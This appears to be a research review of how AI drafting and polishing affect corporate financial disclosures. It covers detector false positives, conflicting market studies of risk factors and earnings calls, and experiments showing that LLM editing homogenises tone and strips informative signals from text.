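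| Blankespoor and colleagues | Five types of financial disclosure | Share of new text | 2024 | Up to 4.5% |
| Aerts | PR Newswire releases | Share of releases with any AI text | June 2026 | 48% |

Most of the gap in AI use between press releases and financial disclosures is probably real. A press release may announce a new product or a charity partnership, and an awkward sentence in it does the company little harm. An error in a mandatory report can lead to investor lawsuits and regulatory action. Chiu cites the British penalties against the supermarket chain Tesco in 2017 and Metro Bank in 2022 as examples. Companies therefore have good reason to let people write, or at least rewrite, their mandatory reports.

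The companies also differ, since anyone can pay to distribute a press release, whereas many of the companies that file annual reports with the SEC are large and long established. Liang and colleagues found that AI wrote 14.1 percent of the text in LinkedIn job advertisements from small companies founded after 2015, and 4.0 percent in those from small companies founded before 1980.

Blankespoor and colleagues' figure of 4.5 percent is a share of new text, not of the whole report. In the median 10-K that Dyer and colleagues studied, about 22,500 of 37,370 words were in sentences that reused phrases from the previous year's report. If AI wrote 4.5 percent of the rest, that would be about 670 words, or less than 2 percent of the document. But those words would all be in the part that changed, where Cohen and colleagues found information that investors had missed. They could therefore affect what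 readers learn more than their share of the report suggests.

### What companies say

Some finance chiefs have openly described their use of AI. Thad Trent of the chipmaker ON Semiconductor told Maurer that the company used to ask AI for one paragraph of a section and was reaching the point of asking for all of it. He said that AI was getting better at writing the MD&A, and that the manager responsible for regulatory reports had less and less to edit. AI had helped the company cut the time between closing its books and reporting its results from ten days to about eight.

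Marie Myers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise said her company was preparing to use its model for a first draft of its financial statements. She hoped AI would eventually write both the financial and non-financial parts of its SEC filings, with people still checking them. The company was already using an AI platform to predict analysts' questions and assess the tone of its executives' answers.

In an informal poll at a finance executives' event in April 2025, 28 percent of attendees said they used generative AI to help prepare external reports such as 10-Ks, another 16 percent said they used it extensively, and 57 percent said they did not use it (figures are rounded). CommPro's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention When AI Writes for AI* reports that nearly 60 percent of investor relations staff in a 2025 National Investor Relations Institute survey used AI in their work.

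These percentages are far higher than 4.5 percent, but they count anyone who uses AI at all. An investor relations officer who uses a chatbot only to rehearse analysts' questions is part of the 60 percent, despite putting no AI text into disclosures. People who answer a poll at an event may not be typical either.

In Britain, DIGIT reports that Falcon Windsor and Insig AI worked with 40 listed companies and found that AI use in reporting was increasing, often without a policy or training. The two firms recommend that every report include a general statement on whether the company used generative AI. In the longer term, they want companies to confirm that they did not use it in sections on opinions or the future. If companies followed this advice, researchers could test their detectors on real reports instead of samples they had made themselves.

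### Polished text and legal prose

Detectors are least dependable on text that a person wrote and a model then polished. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five language models polish each of 300 human-written texts from six fields, none of them company filings. Some instructions asked for anything from "extremely minor" to major changes, while others set the percentage of words to change, from 1 to 75. The researchers discarded versions whose meaning had moved too far from the original and ran the remaining texts, about 14,700, through 12 detectors.

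Most of the detectors wrongly flagged between 1 and 8 percent of the unedited human texts. When GPT-4o made extremely minor edits to the texts, the detectors flagged between 10 and 75 percent. In one such text, a diary entry about moving house, many of the edits were commas and capital letters. When an older model, Llama 2, made the extremely minor edits, three commercial detectors also flagged many of the texts: ZeroGPT 32 percent, Pangram 43 percent and GPTZero 65 percent.

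Detectors often flagged heavily polished texts at about the same rate as lightly polished ones. RoBERTa-large flagged 48 percent of texts with minor edits and 52 percent of those with major edits. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1 percent of texts when the polishing model was told to change 1 percent of the words, and 9.6 percent when it was told to change 75 percent. The choice of polishing model made a bigger difference. Across all degrees of polishing, the detectors flagged 46 percent of texts polished by Llama 2 but only 23 percent of those polished by the newer DeepSeek-V3.

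Saha and Feizi recommend replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a graded one and training detectors on polished text. Later work has moved partly in this direction. For a 2026 study of the web, Pew Research Center used a tool called Open Pangram to find pages that AI had probably written or "substantially edited". This definition includes human drafts that AI heavily edited, but doesn't distinguish them from pages written entirely by AI.

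Detectors might also flag legal prose that people wrote, because some of them measure how predictable the words are to a language model, and boilerplate is predictable whoever writes it. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by running a detector on filings from before ChatGPT, where almost any flag is a mistake. Looking only at new text also helps, because it excludes the paragraphs that companies repeat every year, but it still includes new boilerplate, such as the generic passages that Dyer and colleagues found after regulators introduced new requirements. If lawyers write more of these passages by hand, a detector might show a false increase in AI use.

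Failing to detect AI polishing is the more serious problem when the concern is lost information. Suppose an assistant edits the annual report of the company with the unfinished plant, and its only change is to delete the hedge about the opening date. The measured share of AI text would be close to zero, but shareholders would have lost the one phrase that hinted at trouble.

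## Do investors learn less from AI-drafted disclosures?

Even a small amount of AI drafting could matter if it changes what investors learn. Researchers can't observe learning directly, so they measure how share prices, trading and analysts' forecasts respond to documents with more or less AI-like text. The main studies disagree. Investors seem to have learned less from risk factors that AI helped to write, while two studies of earnings calls disagree with each other.

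### The studies side by side

In a study described by Esade, Giulia Redigolo and Niccolò Marcarini analysed more than five million sentences from US companies' risk sections between 2019 and 2024, comparing those from before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. AI-generated sentences rose by 38 percent after the launch, and the more of them a risk section contained, the less investors appeared to learn from it.

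*More Than Human*, which Xiaoyu (Joanna) Wang of Peking University HSBC Business School presented in April 2026, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the presentations that open earnings calls. AI-generated language in these presentations was more consistent in logic and tone than human language, and market responses suggest that investors learned more from it. The authors attribute this to higher "information density" rather than easier reading.

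Irons also studied earnings calls, but asked how closely returns follow the tone of the text. Returns followed tone more closely when the text did not resemble AI writing, and Irons concludes that AI-like text "may mute responses to information in disclosure".

| Study | Text and period | How AI-like text differed | What happened in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redigolo and Marcarini | Risk factors, 2019 to 2024 | Shorter, easier to read, more standardised, more repetitive from year to year, less specific | Lower trading volume, weaker price reaction, slower price discovery, no clear fall in overall price efficiency |
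| Irons | Earnings calls, before and after GPT-4's release in early 2023 | More positive, less uncertain, more about the future | Tone less closely related to returns |
| *More Than Human* | Earnings call presentations, 2015 to 2024 | More positive, more sophisticated, more consistent | Larger response to earnings releases, tighter bid-ask spreads, smaller forecast errors |

### What the market measures record

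The price reaction, or abnormal return, is the change in a share's price around a disclosure minus the change that general market movements would predict. If a share rises 3 percent on a day when similar shares rise 1 percent, its abnormal return is 2 percent. To measure how much news a text contained, researchers usually look only at the size of the abnormal return, whether it is positive or negative, as Hope and colleagues did. Trading volume, the number of shares that change hands, tends to rise when investors revise their opinions by different amounts, which may happen because they learned a lot from the text or because it confused them.

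Price discovery is the process by which trading makes a price reflect the news. Suppose a filing eventually moves a share from $50 to $52. If the price is $51.50 after ten minutes, three quarters of the price discovery is complete, compared with only a quarter if the price is $50.50.

The bid-ask spread is the gap between the price at which a dealer will buy a share and the higher price at which the dealer will sell it. Part of the gap protects the dealer against customers who know more. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $48 or $52. One customer in five knows which, and the others buy or sell at random. If the share is worth $52, 60 percent of orders will be to buy (the informed 20 percent and half of the other 80). If it is worth $48, only 40 percent of orders will be to buy. A dealer who receives an order to buy should therefore see a 60 percent chance that the share is worth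 $52, which gives it an average value of $50.40. After an order to sell, the average value is $49.60. A dealer who quotes those two prices breaks even, and the spread is 80 cents. If a disclosure narrowed the possible values to $49 and $51, the spread would fall to 40 cents.

A forecast error is the difference between the earnings analysts predict and the earnings the company reports. Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, finds that analysts revise their forecasts most right after earnings calls, so a more informative call could well make forecasts more accurate. Errors can also shrink because managers hint at a target they are sure to reach.

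### Why a quiet filing day is hard to interpret

A weak price reaction can mean that the filing contained little information, that investors were slow to read it, or that they already knew the news. Suppose the delay at the Rotterdam plant reduces the value of the company's shares from $50 to $48. The price could follow any of these paths:

| Situation | Day before filing | Day after filing | A month later | After the company announces the delay |
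|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filing omits the delay | $50 | $50 | $50 | $48 |
| The filing mentions the delay, but investors read slowly | $50 | $50 | $48 | $48 |
| Executives already mentioned the delay on the earnings call | $48 | $48 | $48 | $48 |

The price does not move on the filing day in any row, so researchers can tell the three situations apart only by tracking the price before the filing and for some time after it.

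Investors are often slow to absorb the information in filings, even when people write them, so a weak initial market reaction is weak evidence that a filing was uninformative. The investment firm Alpha Architect describes research in which an AI-based measure of the information in narrative disclosures predicted returns up to 12 months ahead. Cohen and colleagues found similar results for changes in wording.

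Redigolo and Marcarini offer two explanations for investors' muted reaction to AI-assisted risk sections. The first is friction, because new information is harder to find when the language around it is standard, especially on days when dozens of companies file at once. The second is rational inattention, where investors spend less effort on a source when they expect to gain less from it. Inattention can explain a difference between filings only if investors have some idea which companies' risk sections are worth reading, perhaps from previous years. If they had lowered their expectations of every company, they would neglect the human-written sections too, and comparing filings would not reveal the effect.

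The evidence on wording makes lost information a more likely explanation for the weak market response than slow reading alone. The AI-assisted sections were less specific, and Hope and colleagues found that less specific risk factors moved prices less in filings from before AI drafting. Esade's *From progress to loss*, a podcast episode with Redigolo, also links the loss of company-specific detail to the market's reaction. But if low specificity explains the weak response, vague sections written by a lawyer without AI should get the same response. Researchers could check this by comparing AI-assisted and human-written sections that are equally specific.

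A price is efficient if it reflects the available information. In the table's first row, $50 is an efficient price until the company announces the delay, because outsiders could not have known about it. If filings become less informative, prices can therefore remain just as efficient while moving further from what the shares are worth. The finding that overall price efficiency did not clearly deteriorate does not rule this out.

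Price reactions may also be the wrong test for risk factors. *How Much of a 10-K Matters* (2026) argues that the language in this section is best suited to telling readers about volatility, the size of future price swings. Suppose a new risk factor reveals that a share now worth $50 will be worth either $40 or $60 next year. Investors had expected $48 or $52. The average is still $50, so the price might hardly move, even though a shareholder who can't afford a large loss has learned something important. The market outcomes that Esade reports might all miss this.

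### What a weaker link between tone and returns implies

Irons's result does not follow automatically from the more positive tone of AI-like text. Making every script sound cheerful does not by itself stop tone from distinguishing good quarters from bad ones, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a company's script scores 3 for positive tone when it has good news and 1 when it has bad news, and its share price rises or falls by 2 percent accordingly. Returns differ by four percentage points over two points of tone, or two percentage points per point. Now suppose an assistant makes the scripts more cheerful and more alike, so that they score 3.2 and 2.8. If investors still get the news from the financial figures, the share price will still rise or fall by 2 percent, and the relationship between tone and returns will steepen to ten percentage points per point of tone.

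The relationship weakens if the remaining differences in tone have little to do with the news, which could happen if they depend mainly on the model's tendencies or the wording of a prompt. It also weakens if investors decide that the tone of such scripts isn't worth their attention, or if the differences become much smaller than the errors in the program that scores tone. In the first two cases, the script has lost some of its value as a signal. In the third, a careful listener might still notice differences that the program misses.

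Company size and age could also explain this result. Irons found AI-like text more often in smaller and younger companies, whose shares move for many reasons unrelated to the tone of a script. Tone could predict returns poorly at these companies whether or not AI writes the scripts. Comparing the same companies before and after they started using AI would reduce this problem.

Irons's finding is compatible with those of *More Than Human*. If an AI-drafted presentation contains more facts, investors may react strongly to the facts and take less notice of the tone. *More Than Human* found larger responses to earnings releases as a whole, while Irons measured how much of the movement in returns follows the tone of the text.

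### Risk lists and rehearsed calls

The sharper conflict, between the results for risk factors and those for earnings calls, may be partly due to what each document starts from. A call script starts from the quarter's results, so the writer has new figures to give the assistant, but a risk section often starts from last year's version. If a lawyer asks a model to describe the risk of cyberattacks without giving it details of the company's systems, the model can only produce a description that would suit many companies.

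In the two studies, AI-like text was easier to read than human text in risk factors but linguistically more sophisticated in earnings calls. Risk factors are among the hardest business prose to read and executives speak fairly plainly, so models may be moving both towards the same middle style. This could make risk factors more useful to investors and earnings calls less useful.

An earnings call also has a safeguard that a 10-K lacks, since analysts can ask minutes later for information the script omits, such as the cost of repairing the Rotterdam plant. Irons found no increase in AI-like text in executives' answers, so people probably still compose most of them. The price reaction to an earnings release may reflect those answers and the financial results as well as the script. AI drafting could therefore appear harmless when informative answers follow a thin script. Researchers could use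 minute-by-minute prices to separate the response to the prepared remarks from the response to the answers.

Another version of the abstract for *More Than Human* adds that the benefits of AI text were greater when the chief executive's own way of speaking was unclear or inconsistent in tone. If a chief executive is hard to follow in good years and bad, investors learn nothing from the lack of clarity, so they lose no information and save effort when AI removes it. But if a chief executive becomes hard to follow only when a project is in trouble, AI could remove a useful warning, and a study based on personal style would not capture that loss.

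Some evidence from outside company disclosures suggests that the setting can reverse the effect of AI writing. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied posts about shares on two websites from 2022 to 2024. AI content improved price discovery on Seeking Alpha, which curates its articles, but amplified noise trading (trading unrelated to a company's value) on the unmoderated forum r/WallStreetBets. Peng and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the platforms are run and what their users want. Investors' posts are not legal documents, so the study provides little evidence about risk factors in particular, but it makes opposite results for two kinds of disclosure less surprising.

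### Sentences flagged before ChatGPT existed

Part of the disagreement may come from the detectors. Nearly four of the six years in Redigolo and Marcarini's sample came before ChatGPT's launch, as did nearly eight of the ten years in the sample used in *More Than Human*. A 38 percent rise also implies that the detector attributed some sentences from before the launch to AI, and most of those were probably written by people.

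A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that every flag before the launch was false, that the false positive rate did not change, and that the 38 percent refers to the share of sentences flagged. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of human sentences and correctly flags 90 percent of AI sentences. After the launch it flags 1.38 times as many as before, or 6.9 percent. If a is the true share of AI sentences, then

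0.069 = 0.9a + 0.05(1 − a),

which gives a = 0.022, or 2.2 percent. Out of 1,000 sentences, AI wrote 22 and the detector catches 20 of them. It also flags 49 of the 978 that people wrote. So 49 of the 69 flagged sentences, or 71 percent, are human.

This result hardly depends on the assumed error rate. The human-written share of flagged sentences is 72 percent if the false positive rate is 1 percent, and 70 percent if it is 8 percent. Most of the detectors that Saha and Feizi tested on unedited human texts had false positive rates in this range. The human-written share would be lower if companies were already using AI before the launch, or if the researchers corrected for false positives.

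If the calculation is roughly right, filings differ in measured AI use mainly because their human-written sentences resemble a model's to different degrees. In risk factors, the most likely cause is boilerplate. For example, in 200 filings written without any AI, a detector might flag 8 percent of sentences in the half that are full of standard wording and 2 percent in the half that are specific. If prices move less after the standard filings, as research from before ChatGPT would lead us to expect, a researcher will find that "AI use" goes with weaker price reactions. Companies also repeat text from year to year, which makes the problem worse because a sentence wrongly flagged in 2020 may still be in the report in 2024.

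On AAC&U's *Academic Minute Podcast* (2023), Yi Cao described a study of earnings calls that took place before ChatGPT. The researchers had a chatbot answer the analysts' questions and measured how far the executives' real answers differed from the chatbot's. According to Alpha Architect, the sample consisted of 104,932 calls from 2004 to 2020. Answers that differed more were associated with stronger market reactions, smaller forecast errors and more liquid shares.

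None of those executives could have used ChatGPT. Their answers resembled its output because they were generic, and Cao notes that boilerplate can serve as cover when a company's prospects are unclear. A researcher who mistook the resemblance for evidence of AI drafting would have concluded that AI made the calls less informative.

This mistake can't easily explain the finding in *More Than Human* that AI-like presentations were more informative. But a detector might flag a presentation because it is fluent and well organised. Companies with skilled investor relations staff would then appear to use more AI, and they might also have tighter spreads and more accurate forecasts for other reasons. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* shows that some companies had begun adapting their language to software well before ChatGPT. Those that expected more machine readers avoided words that algorithms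 treat as negative, and their executives sounded more positive and excited to programs that analyse speech. This older practice could partly explain a positive tone that a researcher attributes to AI drafting.

So false positives could have made AI look harmful in risk factors and helpful in earnings calls, even if it had no effect on either. Some evidence counts against this explanation. Irons found more AI-like text at smaller and younger companies, which probably had less polished scripts and wider spreads than average. The contrast between prepared remarks and answers in the same study also points to real AI drafting.

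A simple check would be to repeat each analysis using only the years before ChatGPT. If AI-like risk factors already coincided with weak price reactions in 2019, 2020 and 2021, AI drafting did not cause the pattern. Hope and colleagues ran the same kind of check on specificity. Another option is to subtract each company's average score before ChatGPT from its later scores, to remove any resemblance to AI writing that its disclosures always had.

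### Which companies choose AI

Even if AI text could be detected perfectly, companies that choose to use AI may differ from those that don't. *More Than Human* reports that managers with stronger incentives to distort investors' perceptions tended to use less AI-generated text, and takes this as a sign that AI does not help managers to mislead. But it also means that the companies using more AI tended to have less to hide, so investors might learn more from their calls even if people wrote every word.

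The subject of the calls could have a similar effect. Mirova's *Corporate Responses to Generative AI*, an asset manager's summary of research by Jia, Li, Ma and Xu, describes 6,163 transcripts from 2,015 companies. The share of calls that mentioned generative AI rose from 0.34 percent in the third quarter of 2022 to 9.25 percent soon after ChatGPT's release, and these calls drew larger returns and more trading. Companies that are keen to talk about AI are probably also keen to write with it, so a strong response to one of their calls may be a response to an AI product announcement.

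Some companies may use AI mainly to save money. *More Than Human* found that AI lowered wage costs in investor relations, though it did not reduce the risk of litigation or help companies obscure bad news. But AI use differs between managers with strong and weak incentives to mislead, which suggests that cost is not the only motive. If it were, AI use would have little to do with how much a company wanted to reveal, and comparing companies that use AI with those that don't would be fairer.

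The authors try to deal with selection by using instrumental variables. An instrument is something that changes how much AI a company uses but can affect the market only through that use. Suppose, to invent a case, that some companies' communications agencies adopt an AI writing tool and others do not. AI then writes 12 percent of the scripts of companies with the first kind of agency and 2 percent of the scripts of the rest. Their average spreads are 0.28 percent and 0.30 percent of the share price. Dividing the difference in spreads by the difference in AI text gives an effect of

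(0.28 − 0.30) / (12 − 2) = −0.002

percentage points for each additional percentage point of AI text.

The calculation fails if the agencies differ in other ways. For example, those that adopted the tool could also have been better at preparing executives for analysts' questions, and if that preparation alone reduced spreads by 0.02 percentage points, the true effect of AI would be zero. No statistical test can fully rule this out, so readers have to judge whether the instrument is plausible, but neither abstract of *More Than Human* names it.

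A good instrument would solve the selection problem and also reduce the error from false positives. These should be about equally common at companies with either kind of agency, so they would largely cancel out when the researcher subtracts one group's results from the other's. The causal claim in *More Than Human* could therefore be stronger than one based on a simple comparison of filings, such as the comparison Esade describes for risk factors, though how much stronger depends on the instrument.

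### Investors have assistants too

ChatGPT changed how investors read disclosures as well as how companies write them. *When AI Reads the 10-Ks* (Huh, 2026) measures how well ChatGPT can interpret each company's disclosures. After ChatGPT's release, informed trading fell more at companies whose disclosures it interpreted well, as did the part of trading costs that protects dealers against better-informed customers.

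In the earlier dealer example, the spread was 80 cents when one customer in five knew the share's value. If only one in ten has an advantage over the rest, the spread falls to 40 cents, as it did when the disclosure became more informative. Text that is easy for a language model to interpret may also look AI-written to a detector. Investors' use of AI could then explain part of the tighter spreads reported in *More Than Human*, even if the disclosures had not improved.

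Companies may also have changed how much they disclose. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* predicts that some will reveal less when investors read with AI. Investors know that AI output may be invented, so they give less weight to genuine disclosures, and a company's silence stands out less. After ChatGPT's launch, companies whose investors relied more on AI reduced their voluntary disclosures. Investors processed information faster, but the researchers found no evidence of a net increase in information quality. A study that compares filings before and after 2022 could mistake this drop in disclosure for an effect of AI drafting.

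Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 shows that a larger price reaction is not always a good sign. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that Italian analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Prices reacted more to earnings news, and bid-ask spreads widened. With less analysis available beforehand, more of the news probably came as a surprise. In *More Than Human*, larger reactions came with tighter spreads and smaller forecast errors, which is much better evidence of informative calls than larger reactions alone.

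Better reading tools may make AI-assisted risk sections easier to read. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* describes AlphaSense, a platform where investors can ask whether a company such as Tesla has materially changed its accounting policies in recent years and get an answer with citations. As more investors use such tools, the muted reactions to risk factors should fade if slow reading caused them, but persist if the cause was missing information.

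Missing information would affect some investors more than others. Redigolo and Marcarini found that higher AI use in risk sections was associated with more trading by individual (retail) investors but lower total volume. If retail trading rose in absolute terms, professional trading must have fallen by more than the total did. Esade suggests that sophisticated investors can use other sources to make up for a vague risk section, while less sophisticated investors are more likely to take it at face value. Huh found that AI reading tools narrow the gap between the two groups, but only by helping people interpret public information. An AI assistant can help a retail investor find a changed sentence in a long filing, but if the company has left out the cost of a repair, a professional with other sources is more likely to discover it.

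## Does AI editing make tone more uniform, and is information lost with it?

The market studies compare finished documents, so they cannot show what an assistant changed in any one of them. Researchers can observe those changes by giving a model a human draft to edit and comparing the two versions. But almost all such experiments have used essays, emails, personal stories or online comments, so their results apply to company reports only by analogy.

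### Essays before and after editing

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without AI. Among the 55, 28 used the model for little or none of their text and 27 relied on it heavily. The share of essays that stayed neutral on the question was 68.9 percent higher among the heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30 percent of the essays written without AI had been neutral, about 51 percent of the heavy users' would have been. The heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, although they were just as satisfied with them.

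Access to the model was random, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and some of them would have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem.

A second experiment compared human and AI revisions of the same 86 essays about self-driving cars. Students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised them after an expert commented on each draft. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They compared the versions using embeddings, lists of numbers computed from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved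 them further and mostly in the same direction, to a region that contained no human essays.

The paper reports large changes even under instructions to make "minimal" edits, but the prompt with that label asked the model to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, which allows much more than minimal edits. In tests with GPT-5 mini and Gemini, that prompt changed the essays about five to nine times as much as a request to revise them for grammar.

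Even a grammar edit can change a text's meaning. One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku's grammar revision reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The expert's comments may have prompted some of this rewriting, since GPT-5 mini and Gemini's grammar edits changed the essays about three times as much with the comments as without them.

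When the models could edit the essays freely, they increased positive words by 37 to 54 percent and negative words by 24 to 38 percent, while the students typically changed either by less than 5 percent. The models' edits therefore did not make the essays less emotional. But these average changes do not show whether the essays became more alike in tone, which depends on how much they differed from one another before and after editing.

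### Do the differences shrink?

Homogenisation is the growing likeness of texts by different authors or organisations. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured it by having three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science papers from before ChatGPT. They scored the complexity of each text's writing and calculated the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average. Across models and types of text, polishing generally reduced the variance by 21 to 50 percent. In one exception, the variance of the scientific texts rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama 3 corrected their syntax and grammar.

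The closest evidence to corporate writing comes from a game in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), in which Nguyen, Fu and colleagues had players act as a human resources officer and write difficult emails, such as one refusing a new employee a private office. The researchers collected more than 600 emails by people and models, and a model rated their empathy and formality. The human emails varied widely, while the AI emails were mostly both formal and empathetic. When models rewrote human emails, they made them more formal and empathetic, and changed the curt and casual ones most. The rewriting often helped, according to a model that judged whether each email had achieved its goal. But a head office that receives only courteous emails from its plants may find it harder to tell which plant manager is alarmed.

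Published writing shows a weaker effect. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 14,262 papers from a large computing conference between 1982 and 2026. Vocabulary became more varied in recent years. Papers shared more phrases from 2021, before ChatGPT, but phrase sharing had returned to its historical level by 2026. In community news articles, Sourati and colleagues found that variance fell after ChatGPT's launch, but the amount of AI text did not significantly predict the changes. They suggest that professional editing may limit homogenisation. Disclosure committees and lawyers might also limit it in company reports, although years of boilerplate have already made those reports less varied.

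The choice of model also matters. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) found that essays people wrote with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, were more alike than essays people wrote alone, but essays written with the original GPT-3 were not.

### Wording and ideas

Texts can become more alike in wording while their ideas remain as different as before. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, tested this with computer code, where wording and ideas are easier to separate. He studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on the data science site Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. After ChatGPT's release, programs for the same contest became more alike in wording, but he found no such change in their approach to the problem.

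The clearest example is the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's results repeatable. By May 2026, 91.9 percent of the programs that set a seed used 42, which was already a popular choice. Variable names and the code for loading data also became more alike, but the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not. Burtch attributes this difference to contestants telling the assistant which algorithm to use but leaving the other choices to its defaults.

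Contestants also have a reason to be different, because they want to win. Burtch expects ideas to converge more without that incentive, and a company gains little from an original section on cyberattacks.

If his explanation holds for disclosures, editing should preserve facts better than tone. A finance team that asks for a paragraph about the Rotterdam plant will probably specify the length and cost of the delay. It is less likely to specify how worried the paragraph should sound, so that is left to the model. Unlike variable names, which don't affect what a program does, tone can be part of the information readers get from a report.

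Abdulhai and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that models do change meaning. Some of this disagreement comes from what each study uses for comparison. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had three more recent models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrite 300 personal stories. The average similarity in meaning between originals and rewrites was 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts, and he concluded that the form had changed more than the meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding program in some of their tests, but compared the models' edits with the students' own. A model's edit can be much closer in meaning to the original than an unrelated text is, and still change the meaning more than a human's edit would.

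A similarity score can also stay high despite small, important changes. Deleting "we believe" from the sentence about the plant's opening date would probably have almost no effect on the score.

### Who wrote this?

AI rewriting also makes it harder to recognise an author. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, trained a program to identify writers from their original texts and then tested it on rewritten ones. One test used workplace emails by 20 people at the energy company Enron. The program named the right author for 71 percent of the original emails but only 19 percent of those an assistant had rewritten for clarity and professionalism. Guessing would be right 5 percent of the time. Results were similar with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash as the assistant. Accuracy fell much less when the assistant corrected only grammar and spelling, but telling it to preserve the author's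 voice while rewriting prevented little of the drop.

For news articles, the same program's accuracy fell by only one percentage point. Each journalist covered a particular subject, so the program could still identify the author from that after the style had changed.

Texts can become more alike, and their authors harder to identify, without readers losing any information about the company. Shareholders do not usually need to know who wrote a paragraph, and a company may reasonably want its report to have a single voice. Losing signs of authorship matters in some cases, for example if a director can recognise the plant manager's blunt style and knows that this manager rarely exaggerates.

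### Polishing as a channel

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, tested whether the variation that polishing removes was informative. They treat polishing as a communication channel. A writer in some state, such as anger, writes a message, an assistant rewrites it, and a reader estimates the writer's state from the new version. Their main measure is retention:

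retention = (rank correlation of the reader's estimates with the true state, using polished text) / (the same correlation, using original text).

A rank correlation is 1 if the reader puts all the writers in the right order and about 0 if the order is no better than chance. Suppose five companies have delayed projects, and the companies' true order from least to most serious delay is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. An analyst who reads the original reports ranks them 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, for a rank correlation of 0.9. The analyst ranks them 2, 1, 4, 5, 3 from the polished reports, for a correlation of 0.6. Retention is 0.6 / 0.9, or 67 percent.

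Chen and Chen used 33,841 short messages that people had labelled for toxicity (how hostile a comment is), politeness, emotion intensity, irony, empathy and distress, which they treated as social signals. They also tested two kinds of content, topic and sentiment (positive, negative or neutral). They read the messages mainly with a language model they had trained on the original messages and labels.

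When asked to polish messages and keep the meaning, Llama 3.1 8B changed 36 percent of the tokens (words or parts of words). The rank correlation for toxicity fell from 0.830 to 0.345, or 42 percent of its original value. Qwen3-14B changed only 10 percent of tokens and kept 94 to 105 percent of every social signal. A figure above 100 percent means the reader did slightly better with the polished text.

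| Editor | Request | Tokens changed | Toxicity signal kept | Politeness signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Correct grammar only | 3% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | Polish, keep the meaning | 10% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | Polish, keep the exact tone | 2% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | Sound more professional | 29% | 60% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct grammar only | 6% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Polish, keep the meaning | 36% | 42% | 67% |
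| Llama 3.1 8B | Polish, keep the exact tone | 37% | 64% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sound more professional | 63% | 28% | 42% |
| Translation software | Into German and back | 21% | 92% | 89% |

The request to sound more professional is probably the closest to what a company would want, and it lost the most information. Even Qwen3-14B, which kept nearly everything when asked to polish the text, kept only 60 percent of the toxicity signal with this request. Asking Qwen3-14B to keep the exact tone worked well, but mainly because the model hardly changed the text.

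AI polishing loses more information than rewording alone would. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21 percent of the tokens but kept 92 percent of the toxicity signal. Polishing with another model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed 25 percent of the tokens and kept 76 percent of the signal. Polishing loses more because it removes language that style guides discourage. Llama, for example, deleted the profanity from 82 percent of the messages that contained any, and profanity is a good indication of hostility.

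The most hostile messages therefore changed most. After Llama polished the comments, the reader's estimates fell by 1.88 standard deviations for the most toxic fifth and by 0.16 for the least toxic fifth. Chen and Chen compare this to an audio compressor, which turns down the loud passages of a recording and leaves the quiet ones alone.

More uniform text could in principle be more informative. An editor who removed only quirks unrelated to hostility would make hostile writers easier to find. Llama did nearly the opposite, removing 95 percent of the variation in the reader's estimates that correlated with the human toxicity ratings, but only 11 percent of the remaining variation.

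### Shift and collapse

Some of this loss may be temporary, because readers can learn what polished wording means. Suppose a reader recognises furious customers by their swearing, and an assistant changes every furious complaint to "I was disappointed" but leaves the mild ones alone. The reader fails to spot the furious customers at first, but learns what "disappointed" means after seeing enough polished complaints. Chen and Chen call this kind of loss a shift. In a collapse, the assistant writes "I was disappointed" for furious and mildly annoyed customers alike, so no reader can tell them apart from the text.

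To separate the two, Chen and Chen retrained their reader on polished messages. For toxicity, its rank correlation on Llama's polished text rose from 0.345 to 0.533, compared with 0.830 for the original reader on original text. The share of the gap that retraining closed was

(0.533 − 0.345) / (0.830 − 0.345) = 0.39,

or 39 percent. For politeness it was 54 percent. Simply telling a different AI reader that an assistant had polished the message, and asking it to judge what the writer originally felt, closed only 6 percent of its own toxicity gap.

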